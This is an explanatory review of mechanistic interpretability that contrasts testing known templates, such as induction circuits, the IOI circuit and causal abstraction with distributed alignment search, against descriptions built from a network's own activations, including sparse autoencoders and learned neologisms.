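# Known templates and new descriptions in mechanistic interpretability

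## Two ways to describe what a network does inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output from its input. The field exists because nobody writes that computation. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights (often billions of numbers), and they can measure the resulting system's abilities but mostly can't explain them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding such a system: knowledge of its mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

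A researcher can start with a structure she already knows and look for it in the network, or she can take the network apart and build a description from what she finds. Researchers disagree about which starting point is better and how different the two are.

### Inside a transformer

Much of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. At each layer, the network computes a vector for each token position, called an activation. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token.

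In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote this computation in a form that is easier to analyze in parts. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. They call the running total the residual stream, and it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Later layers can therefore use what an earlier layer added, unless something removes it.

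Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each token up to the current one, then adds a transformed mix of their activations to the current position. Separate weight matrices determine where a head takes information from and what it copies. The MLP block then processes each position separately. It passes the activation through neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

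### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a curve running through one corner of a picture. The concept is loosely defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not firmly commit to any of them.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) represents the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and defines a circuit as any subgraph with at least one path from an input to an output. Other researchers use attention heads, MLP blocks or features as the nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the term "motif" for a small pattern that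 appears in more than one network or task. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B A B A, a language model can predict B because some of its heads together locate an earlier A and the token that came after it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this explanation as an example of a causal account of a network.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations represent features as directions. Each feature has a direction W and, on a given input, a strength x. The activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, so features combine by vector addition, and a more intense feature has a longer vector. A well-known early example is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The weak version of the hypothesis covers some features and the strong version covers all of them. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing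 that the strong version is false for some models. Bereska and Gavves describe an exception in which a language model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. How linear a network looks also depends on which features researchers look for. In a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, researchers at first needed a non-linear readout to recover the positions of black and white pieces, but a linear readout was enough when others looked for "own" and "opponent's" pieces instead.

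Superposition is the representation of more features than an activation has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, each assigned to a feature. The features then interfere with one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two, although none of those four features is present. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, as a common type of neuron does, removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, the same arithmetic removes both and leaves a false reading of 0.31 on the direction between them. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage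 and colleagues varied this sparsity in their toy networks. Superposition works more easily in spaces of many dimensions, because they contain many nearly perpendicular directions.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five such meanings feeds another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections to interpret the single weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard a related effect in the weights as a central difficulty in going from explaining one output to explaining the whole model.

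### Interventions

Looking at activations shows only correlations. For instance, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from activations, but the probe can succeed by relying on information that the network never uses. To find out what a part of the network contributes, researchers use an intervention, which means changing that part during a run and observing the effect on the output.

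In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on "the capital of France is", which it would normally complete with "Paris", but replaces the activation at one chosen layer and position with the stored one from the Italian run. If the output moves towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two answers. If the output doesn't change, the information may lie elsewhere, or another part of the network may hold a copy. The test can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both call for the name of a city, so even if the swapped activation holds "answer with a city", the output won't show it.

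Researchers call this procedure activation patching. Deleting an activation, such as by setting it to zero, is called ablation. An interchange intervention is the same kind of swap as in the example, and it tests a hypothesis when the researcher has an algorithm that predicts what the swap should do.

### Parts first or roles first

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods by whether researchers start with the network's components or with the roles those components might play. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, hypothesize what each one does, and test the hypotheses, going back to an earlier step when a test fails. In concept-based interpretability, they propose concepts that the network might use, then search for parts that correspond to those concepts, typically with probes and a set of labelled examples.

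Méloux and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They divide an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. For a network that recognises rectangles, the what might be detecting edges, then right angles, then checking that there are four right angles, and the where would be a list of the neurons responsible for each step. Where-then-what methods find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret it. What-then-where methods start with candidate algorithms and search the activations for a place where each could be running. The search uses causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions on the algorithm and the network to have matching effects. Méloux and colleagues drew the distinction to ask whether either approach leads to only one explanation.

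The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" are older than either pair of names. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, link "top-down" to work that maps predefined, human-interpretable representations and operations onto parts of a model, and "bottom-up" to work that starts from the smallest elements and builds abstractions upwards. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat the two approaches as the same two stages in opposite order, and apply the names to the two strategies of Méloux and colleagues. They also find that both approaches involve a good deal of improvisation, because top-down researchers have no settled way to come up with candidate algorithms and bottom-up researchers assign meanings to circuits largely by hand.

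Many studies are classified the same way under all three pairs of names, so one distinction can replace all three. A template is a description that researchers fix before they examine the network and then look for inside it. A constructed description is one whose units or roles researchers derive from the network's activations or weights.

The older names don't always group methods the same way, though. Training a probe to detect French text is concept-based and top-down, because the researcher starts with a concept. It isn't what-then-where, because it involves no algorithm, and by the standard of Méloux and colleagues it isn't an explanation. In circuit discovery, researchers pick a task, use interventions to find the heads and MLP blocks on which performance depends, and then work out what those parts do. Méloux and colleagues call this where-then-what, and Sun and Toneva call it bottom-up.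 Sharkey and colleagues, however, classify its first step as concept-based, since the task is a human idea of what the network is doing. They also place distributed alignment search in both of their own categories. This method uses interventions to train a map from a given concept to a subspace of the activations.

Researchers also disagree about what "mechanistic" covers. Bereska and Gavves use the term for bottom-up work and treat concept-based interpretability as a separate paradigm. Sharkey and colleagues count both as mechanistic, and Vilas and colleagues point out that top-down research studies mechanisms too.

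### What a template can fix

The two ways of describing a network are easier to tell apart once we know what the researcher fixed in advance. This may have been the units of the description, the roles of those units, or the whole algorithm.

In an invented example, a small transformer continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinets" with "is", and a researcher wants to know how it gets the verb right. To find out, she has to divide the network into units. She can use the architecture's heads, MLP blocks and neurons, a template that engineers fixed before training. If she distrusts these units because superposition may have spread the relevant features over many neurons, she can instead derive units from activations recorded on thousands of sentences. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a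 large learned dictionary of directions.

The researcher now needs to work out what role each unit plays. She can take a list of possible roles from grammar (plural noun, subject, preposition) or from earlier work on transformers, which describes roles such as "copies the previous token". She can then train probes or check her units against the known patterns one at a time. If she has no list, she collects the sentences on which a unit is most active, traces what it changes later in the network, and writes a label for what she sees. She might find a role that nobody would have put on a list, such as a direction that is active on plural nouns, but only among the first four tokens of a sentence.

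The algorithm is the procedure that connects the units. She might write one down before looking: find the subject, store whether it is singular or plural, choose the verb to match. She can test this with an intervention, taking the activation that supposedly stores the subject's number from the run on "The key to the cabinets" and putting it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should flip from "are" to "is". A rival candidate, "match the nearest noun", fails without any intervention because it gives the wrong verb for both sentences. There may be other rivals she never thinks of, and according to Méloux and colleagues, no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test. Alternatively, she can trace the connections among the units she has labelled and write down the procedure they carry out together. With the odd direction from the last paragraph, that procedure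 might be "if a plural noun occurs among the first four tokens, favour 'are'", which agrees with the grammarian's version on short sentences but fails on many long ones.

A researcher studying verb agreement need not make the same choice each time. She could learn directions from the activations and then test a written algorithm on them. Or she could use the existing attention heads as her units and construct descriptions of their roles. Circuit discovery does roughly this, though more recent versions replace the heads with units from sparse autoencoders. In every variant, she decides that verb agreement is a task worth isolating.

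### Where the reverse-engineering idea came from

The current effort to describe networks from their parts upwards began with the Circuits articles, a series that OpenAI researchers published on Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. In the opening essay, Olah and colleagues compared their programme to the arrival of the microscope and proposed studying individual neurons and even individual weights. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons detect curves, which might have been expected. Others respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, which the researchers had not foreseen.

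Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Researchers from the Circuits project later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They said they planned to find simple motifs in transformers with at most two layers and then use them as templates for describing larger models.

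Olah and his collaborators remain the best-known advocates of construction, and Vilas and colleagues quote him on the aim of studying models "without a priori theories". Sharkey and colleagues also consider reverse engineering necessary, because networks and people may represent the same problem differently, but they still see a role for concept-based methods. Templates have a longer history. Researchers in natural language processing were already probing networks for linguistic structure in 2016, well before anyone called such work mechanistic, and Atticus Geiger and his collaborators later developed causal abstraction as a way to test whole algorithms. Vilas and colleagues, who draw on the history of cognitive neuroscience, are wary of any approach that claims to start without assumptions. They argue that researchers working from the bottom up still have to choose which components to examine,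 at what level of abstraction and under which conditions, and can test an assumption only once they have made it explicit.

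## The case for starting from a known template

If researchers can test an assumption only after stating it, they have a good reason to state it before examining the network. Those who start from a template write down the structure they expect to find, work out what the network should do if that structure is there, and then run the experiment.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, support this approach with an argument about brains. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that even if neuroscientists could record any neuron in as much detail as they liked and change its activity at will, they would still be far from explaining thought, because a good explanation often describes computations at a higher level than neurons. Interpretability researchers are already in roughly this position. They can read and change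 every number in a network whose weights they hold, but they still need a higher-level description, and a template is one that somebody has already written.

A template can also turn out to be wrong, which is probably its main advantage. A researcher who labels a unit after reading the sentences that activate it can nearly always find a label that fits. If she starts from a template, she might predict that swapping one activation will change the verb from "are" to "is". If the verb doesn't change, she has to give up the hypothesis, or at least her guess about where in the network to look.

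If the prediction succeeds, the result is already in terms people understand, such as "the network stores whether the subject is plural". It may also have taken much less work to find. Alpaca, a language model from 2023, computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, and researchers tested how it compares prices without having to label any of them.

### Recognising an induction circuit

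The smallest templates are motifs, and the best-known motif is the induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head in different layers. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to that one. It then takes information from these positions, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query.

Suppose a model reads "Marta Quist waved and Marta", with each word as one token. The text follows the pattern A B … A, and the model should predict B, which is "Quist".

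In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer gives most of its attention at position 2, "Quist", to position 1, "Marta", and adds information about "Marta" to the residual stream at position 2. The activation there now encodes both the current token and the one before it. The head does the same at every position, so the activation at "waved" encodes that "Quist" came before it.

The second step happens in a later layer at position 5, the second "Marta". An induction head there computes a query that matches any key recording "Marta" as the previous token. Only position 2, "Quist", has such a key, so the head copies information from "Quist" to position 5, which raises the score of "Quist" as the next token.

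The circuit needs both heads. Before the previous-token head acts, the activation at "Quist" contains no information about the preceding token. A single head at the second "Marta" could find the first "Marta", but it would have no direct way to pick out the token that follows it.

An induction circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a real one should also work on nonsense. Following earlier work on induction heads, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this as a test in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave a model repeated sequences of random tokens and ran two checks that a suspected induction head could easily fail: whether it attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and whether it raised that token's score.

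### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues applied the test as part of a much larger study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They wanted to explain how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name's average probability was only 49%.

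The researchers looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target. If the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been sending useful information to that target.

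With the final output as the target, three heads in the late layers produced a large drop. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the researchers guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names directly through each head's weights. The name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' scores, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong.

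The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four more heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". In an ordinary run, then, these heads steer attention away from John, the subject, so the researchers named them S-inhibition heads. The heads send two signals, one identifying the name to avoid and the other its position in the sentence. The position signal has the larger effect.

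The S-inhibition heads get their information mostly from the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that write something useful there and found two groups. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads in the other group attend from the second "John" to "went", the token just after the first "John".

Induction heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. Because the researchers knew this motif, they could predict that if the suspected heads were induction heads, previous-token heads had to be supplying their keys at "went". They searched for heads with that effect and found two. The suspected induction heads also passed the test on random tokens.

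The template helped Wang and colleagues correctly recognise the induction heads and know which other component to look for, but the heads' usual function was a poor guide to their function in this task. In the usual account, an induction head copies the token it attends to, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

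The seventh class was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

The complete circuit has 26 heads. To measure its faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the score gap. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether both got worse by the same amount. They mostly did when the researchers chose heads at random or removed a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the two differed by up to 87% of the original gap,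 so the circuit was missing something important. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so the faithfulness score couldn't have revealed the omission. The researchers also left the MLP blocks in place without explaining them, and the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

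Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 small and the IOI task, even though the model is tiny by today's standards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because new findings can be compared with the published circuit. Other researchers have looked for the same circuit in larger models, with mixed results.

### Probing for a named concept

A template can be as small as a single concept, which a researcher can look for by training a probe. For example, to find out whether a model represents the number of a sentence's subject, she labels the subjects of several thousand sentences as singular or plural, runs the model on the sentences and records the activation at one layer and position. She then fits a classifier to most of the activations and tests it on the rest.

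The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each value in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and predicts "plural" if the total exceeds a threshold. If it does much better than guessing on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activation contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The learned weights also give a direction in activation space along which singular and plural subjects differ. Training a classifier at each layer shows roughly where that information becomes easy to read.

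A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. For example, a network that adds three digits, a, b and c, might have a neuron that holds a + b but whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe would read a + b from that neuron perfectly, although the neuron has no effect on the answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A good probe shows only that the first criterion is met. To show that the system uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the verb changes too.

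The last criterion gives a less obvious reason to start with a template. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a swap shows that the activation for subject number was in its plural state. If the researcher was looking for subject number, she can say that the model stored the wrong number and that this caused the mistake. If she wrote her description afterwards, she might decide that the activation stands for "plural subject, or singular subject followed by a plural noun". That description fits the model better, but under it the mistake counts as correct behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same problem for whole algorithms. When a network almost carries out a simple algorithm, a more complicated one that includes the network's errors will fit it better. They suggest that the simpler one may still be the better explanation, but they don't give a rule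 for deciding when.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the intervention test from one concept to a complete algorithm. The adding network is a convenient example.

The researcher begins with an algorithm, (a + b) + c, which adds the first two digits, stores the result as S, and then adds c. She also needs an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activation stands for S and how that part's values correspond to values of S. She guesses that S is at a certain location, L. She doesn't need to guess about the inputs or the output, because she already knows how the network encodes the digits and how to read its answer.

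Next she chooses a base input, 2, 3, 4, which adds up to 9, and a source input, 5, 1, 8, which adds up to 14. She carries out an interchange intervention on the algorithm by taking S from the source and using it in the base. S is 5 + 1 = 6 and c is still 4, so the algorithm gives 10. She then does the same to the network by running it on the source, recording the activation at L, and running it on the base with the recorded activation at L. If L plays the role of S, the network should also output 10.

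Any other answer is evidence against her map. An output of 9 would mean that L had no effect, as with the disconnected neuron. An output of 11 would suggest that L holds b + c, because 2 + (1 + 8) = 11. An output of 12 would suggest that L holds only a.

One successful swap could be luck, so she repeats the test with other pairs. With three digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of those pairs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

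IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested)

If every intervention on the network matches the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map. If only some match, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is lower and measures how close the algorithm comes to being a causal abstraction.

Even with a perfect score, L might hold a and b separately, with the addition happening later. Swapping L would then move both digits together and still produce 10. To rule this out, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of L that holds a alone. If she swaps that part and gets 12, the network stored a and b at L rather than their sum.

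In 2021 Atticus Geiger's group at Stanford tried the method on a much harder problem, natural-language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their data came with a ready-made template, because an algorithm based on natural logic had generated the labels. The algorithm compares matching words in the two sentences, uses the results to compare phrases, and continues up to the whole sentence. For example, it labels the pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" a contradiction. The researchers trained their networks to judge every pair of matching phrases as well as whole sentences. They wanted to know whether a network uses any of the intermediate comparisons when it judges a whole sentence.

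They tested BERT, a Google language model that got 88% of the hardest test sentences right, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that got 46%. For each of 13 intermediate comparisons, they tried dozens of locations. At each location, they made swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples, then searched for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the same answer as the algorithm. To exclude locations that have no effect on the answer, they required at least one swap in the group to change it.

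The best result was for the step that compares the two object noun phrases, where BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts on a group of 383 examples. For the other 12 comparisons, the largest groups ranged from 55 to 214, and for the LSTM no group exceeded 25. Variants of the best candidate that used slightly different words all did worse, though one came close at 372. So BERT seemed to carry out one step of the template on a sizeable minority of the sentences, but this falls well short of showing that it had learned the whole procedure.

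### Learning where to look

Low scores like these are hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be right and the map wrong. Nobody can try every possible location in a large network. The early searches also assumed that each variable has its own neurons, but superposition is a reason to doubt that.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the second problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

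h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The obvious hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second.

Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 1. Taking the first input's value from the source makes both values 1, so the algorithm gives "true". In the network, h₁ from the source (0.60) and h₂ from the base (0.94) add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The swap seems to refute the hypothesis.

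But the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both. If the researcher rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is the first input and the second coordinate is the second input. She can then swap the first coordinate, rotate the result forward again and let the network continue. The neurons now have the values 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, but the researcher had been using the wrong coordinates for the activation.

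Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns this rotation for activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and the number of coordinates that should stand for each variable. DAS starts with some rotation R and makes swaps with it. For one variable, the activation after a swap is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source).

The formula rotates both activations, takes the variable's coordinates from the source (P₁) and all the others from the base (P₀), and rotates the combination back. The network then finishes its run from h′. DAS compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R slightly to bring the two closer, leaving the algorithm and the network's weights fixed. It makes these adjustments by gradient descent, the same method developers use to train networks, and R converges over many pairs.

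The first large test was a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs (A A B B) or differ in both (A B C D), and no if they match in only one (A B C C). People and chimpanzees can learn this, but researchers have not found that most other primates they tested can. Some researchers had argued that neural networks couldn't generalise on such problems because they lack symbols. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

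Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the task and looked for this algorithm. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment with whole neurons. An alternative algorithm that stores only the first object's identity scored at most 0.55, where 0.50 is roughly chance. They also trained a second rotation to test whether the activation for "these two are the same" could be split into the identities of the objects, and this scored 0.51. This suggests that the network stored the relation itself. All these scores come from the pairs used to train DAS, which makes them somewhat less impressive.

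In a version of BERT trained on word relations, such as whether "taxi" implies "car", DAS again found a perfect match for a variable that stores whether one word implies the other. But this time the second rotation split the variable almost completely into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored both identities, and each swap had moved them together.

### How Alpaca compares prices

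*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended distributed alignment search (DAS) to Alpaca, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. This version of DAS also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers previously had to choose by hand. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two limits and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

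The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers couldn't distinguish between them. They tested each algorithm at seven layers and many token positions, and compared the learned rotations with random ones.

| Candidate | What the network would store | Best IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
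| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly score best, especially relative to the random rotations, where their gains are 0.40 and 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for the others. The first two are also compatible with each other, because the two-boundary algorithm adds a variable for the upper limit, which the left-boundary algorithm leaves to a final step. The best scores exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an answer Alpaca would otherwise get wrong.

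The locations of the two boundary variables also made sense. They were in place by layer 10, a token or two after the amount, and reappeared later at the last token, just before the answer. Each took up only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions.

Wu and colleagues then tested the learned rotations under new conditions. A rotation learned for the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range from $2.51 to $5.51. Scores were 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

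They also applied the method to a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The method still reached an IIA of 0.69 in some places, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. That score fell to zero in the checks with new instructions and inputs. The researchers regard those checks as decisive, but they expect chance matches to be more common in very large models. Others have since found more ways a high score can be misleading.

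### Where the candidates come from

Such methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew which algorithm a network was using. One way to know is to write the algorithm first and then build a network from it. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, and Tracr compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers can then check an explanation of the network against the program it was compiled from.

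Sun and Toneva used RASP to build six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each they produced 100 variants with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. They could then test a new measure of whether two networks share an algorithm, which compares the networks' activations without needing a description of the algorithm. Agreement was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. These networks are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them doesn't establish that the measure works on trained networks.

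For trained networks, the template has to come from somewhere else. In the experiments above, it came from psychology, from the rules that had generated the data, or from a task so simple that people could list several ways to do it. Most of what language models do has no such source of templates, so researchers still have to improvise candidates. Sun and Toneva give the example of predicting the next word of ordinary text, for which it is hard to write a complete algorithm.

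Wu and colleagues, who developed the method, also acknowledge that they can test only the algorithms they think of. They could try four on Alpaca because people know several ways to compare a price with two limits. A low score is also weak evidence against an algorithm, since the network might store the right variables in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the search might have stopped at a poor rotation.

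## The case for building the description from the network

Neural networks can solve some problems for which people have no algorithm to propose. For example, nobody can work out a protein's structure by looking at its sequence, but networks can predict it. Sharkey and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers have to reverse engineer networks. A list of familiar concepts and algorithms may not include the ones a network uses to solve such a problem.

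The argument also applies to tasks that people do well. Image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant more by its hide than by its shape. Some have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher who probed such a classifier for fins and scales might find both and never think to look for fingers. A small transformer trained on modular addition learned to use Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Language models may work in equally unfamiliar ways, even though their writing looks human, since a model 1% the size of GPT-3 already predicts the next token better than people do.

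When a template fails a test, the researcher learns that the network does something else, but she doesn't learn what. To find out, she needs a description built from the network's activations or weights.

Such a description won't necessarily contain new science. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews attempts to extract scientific concepts from trained networks. In protein models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered concepts that biologists already had, such as binding sites. In models of single cells, researchers found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, but no sign of how one gene regulates another. Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately, but researchers who probed them for Newtonian mechanics didn't find it. The paper concludes that interpretability explains the model and not the world. The orbit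 result still supports Sharkey's argument, because Newton's laws are the first template any physicist would try, and these networks made good predictions without them.

### New words for unfamiliar concepts

If a network does use a concept that people lack, a researcher who finds it still has to name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words will mislead her. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. A new word for the network's concept would leave open how it differs from the human one.

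The three researchers accept that every concept may have some description in ordinary words, but they think long descriptions are hard to use. If people had no word for "house" and had to describe one each time, they would have trouble talking about houseboats. The researchers also reject the idea that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve, because they expect the gap to widen once systems surpass people. They are skeptical of plans to map all of a network's circuits, since biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and that wasn't enough to understand the worm. Their argument therefore supports developing new concepts but not reverse engineering networks in full detail.

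Researchers train a new word by adding a token with its own embedding to a language model's vocabulary. They put the token in ordinary prompts and pair each prompt with two responses, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Gradient descent then adjusts the embedding to make the fitting response more likely than the other. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so prompts without the new word get the same responses as before.

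The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma, a Google language model, never met these limits on the test prompts when the request used "ensure", and met them much more often with the new word. The second new word meant roughly "different from your last answer". In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its expected chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

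These two words express human concepts to the model. To capture one of the model's own concepts, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a third word on the best and worst of them. Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones, in this new sense of good, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. The negated prompts sometimes produced refusals, which Gemma often scored lowest. The experiment is small, but it gives a rough idea of what Gemma rates as a good answer.

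*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the words moved a small version of Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, though the word for long responses moved it only 36% of the way.

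They also asked the model what the new words meant. To check an answer, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect. Long descriptions, which a second model summarised from the answers to a questionnaire, had 83% of the full effect on average. Single-word synonyms did much worse, at 25% for the first suggestion. For a new word that meant "in one sentence", the model offered an odd synonym, "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

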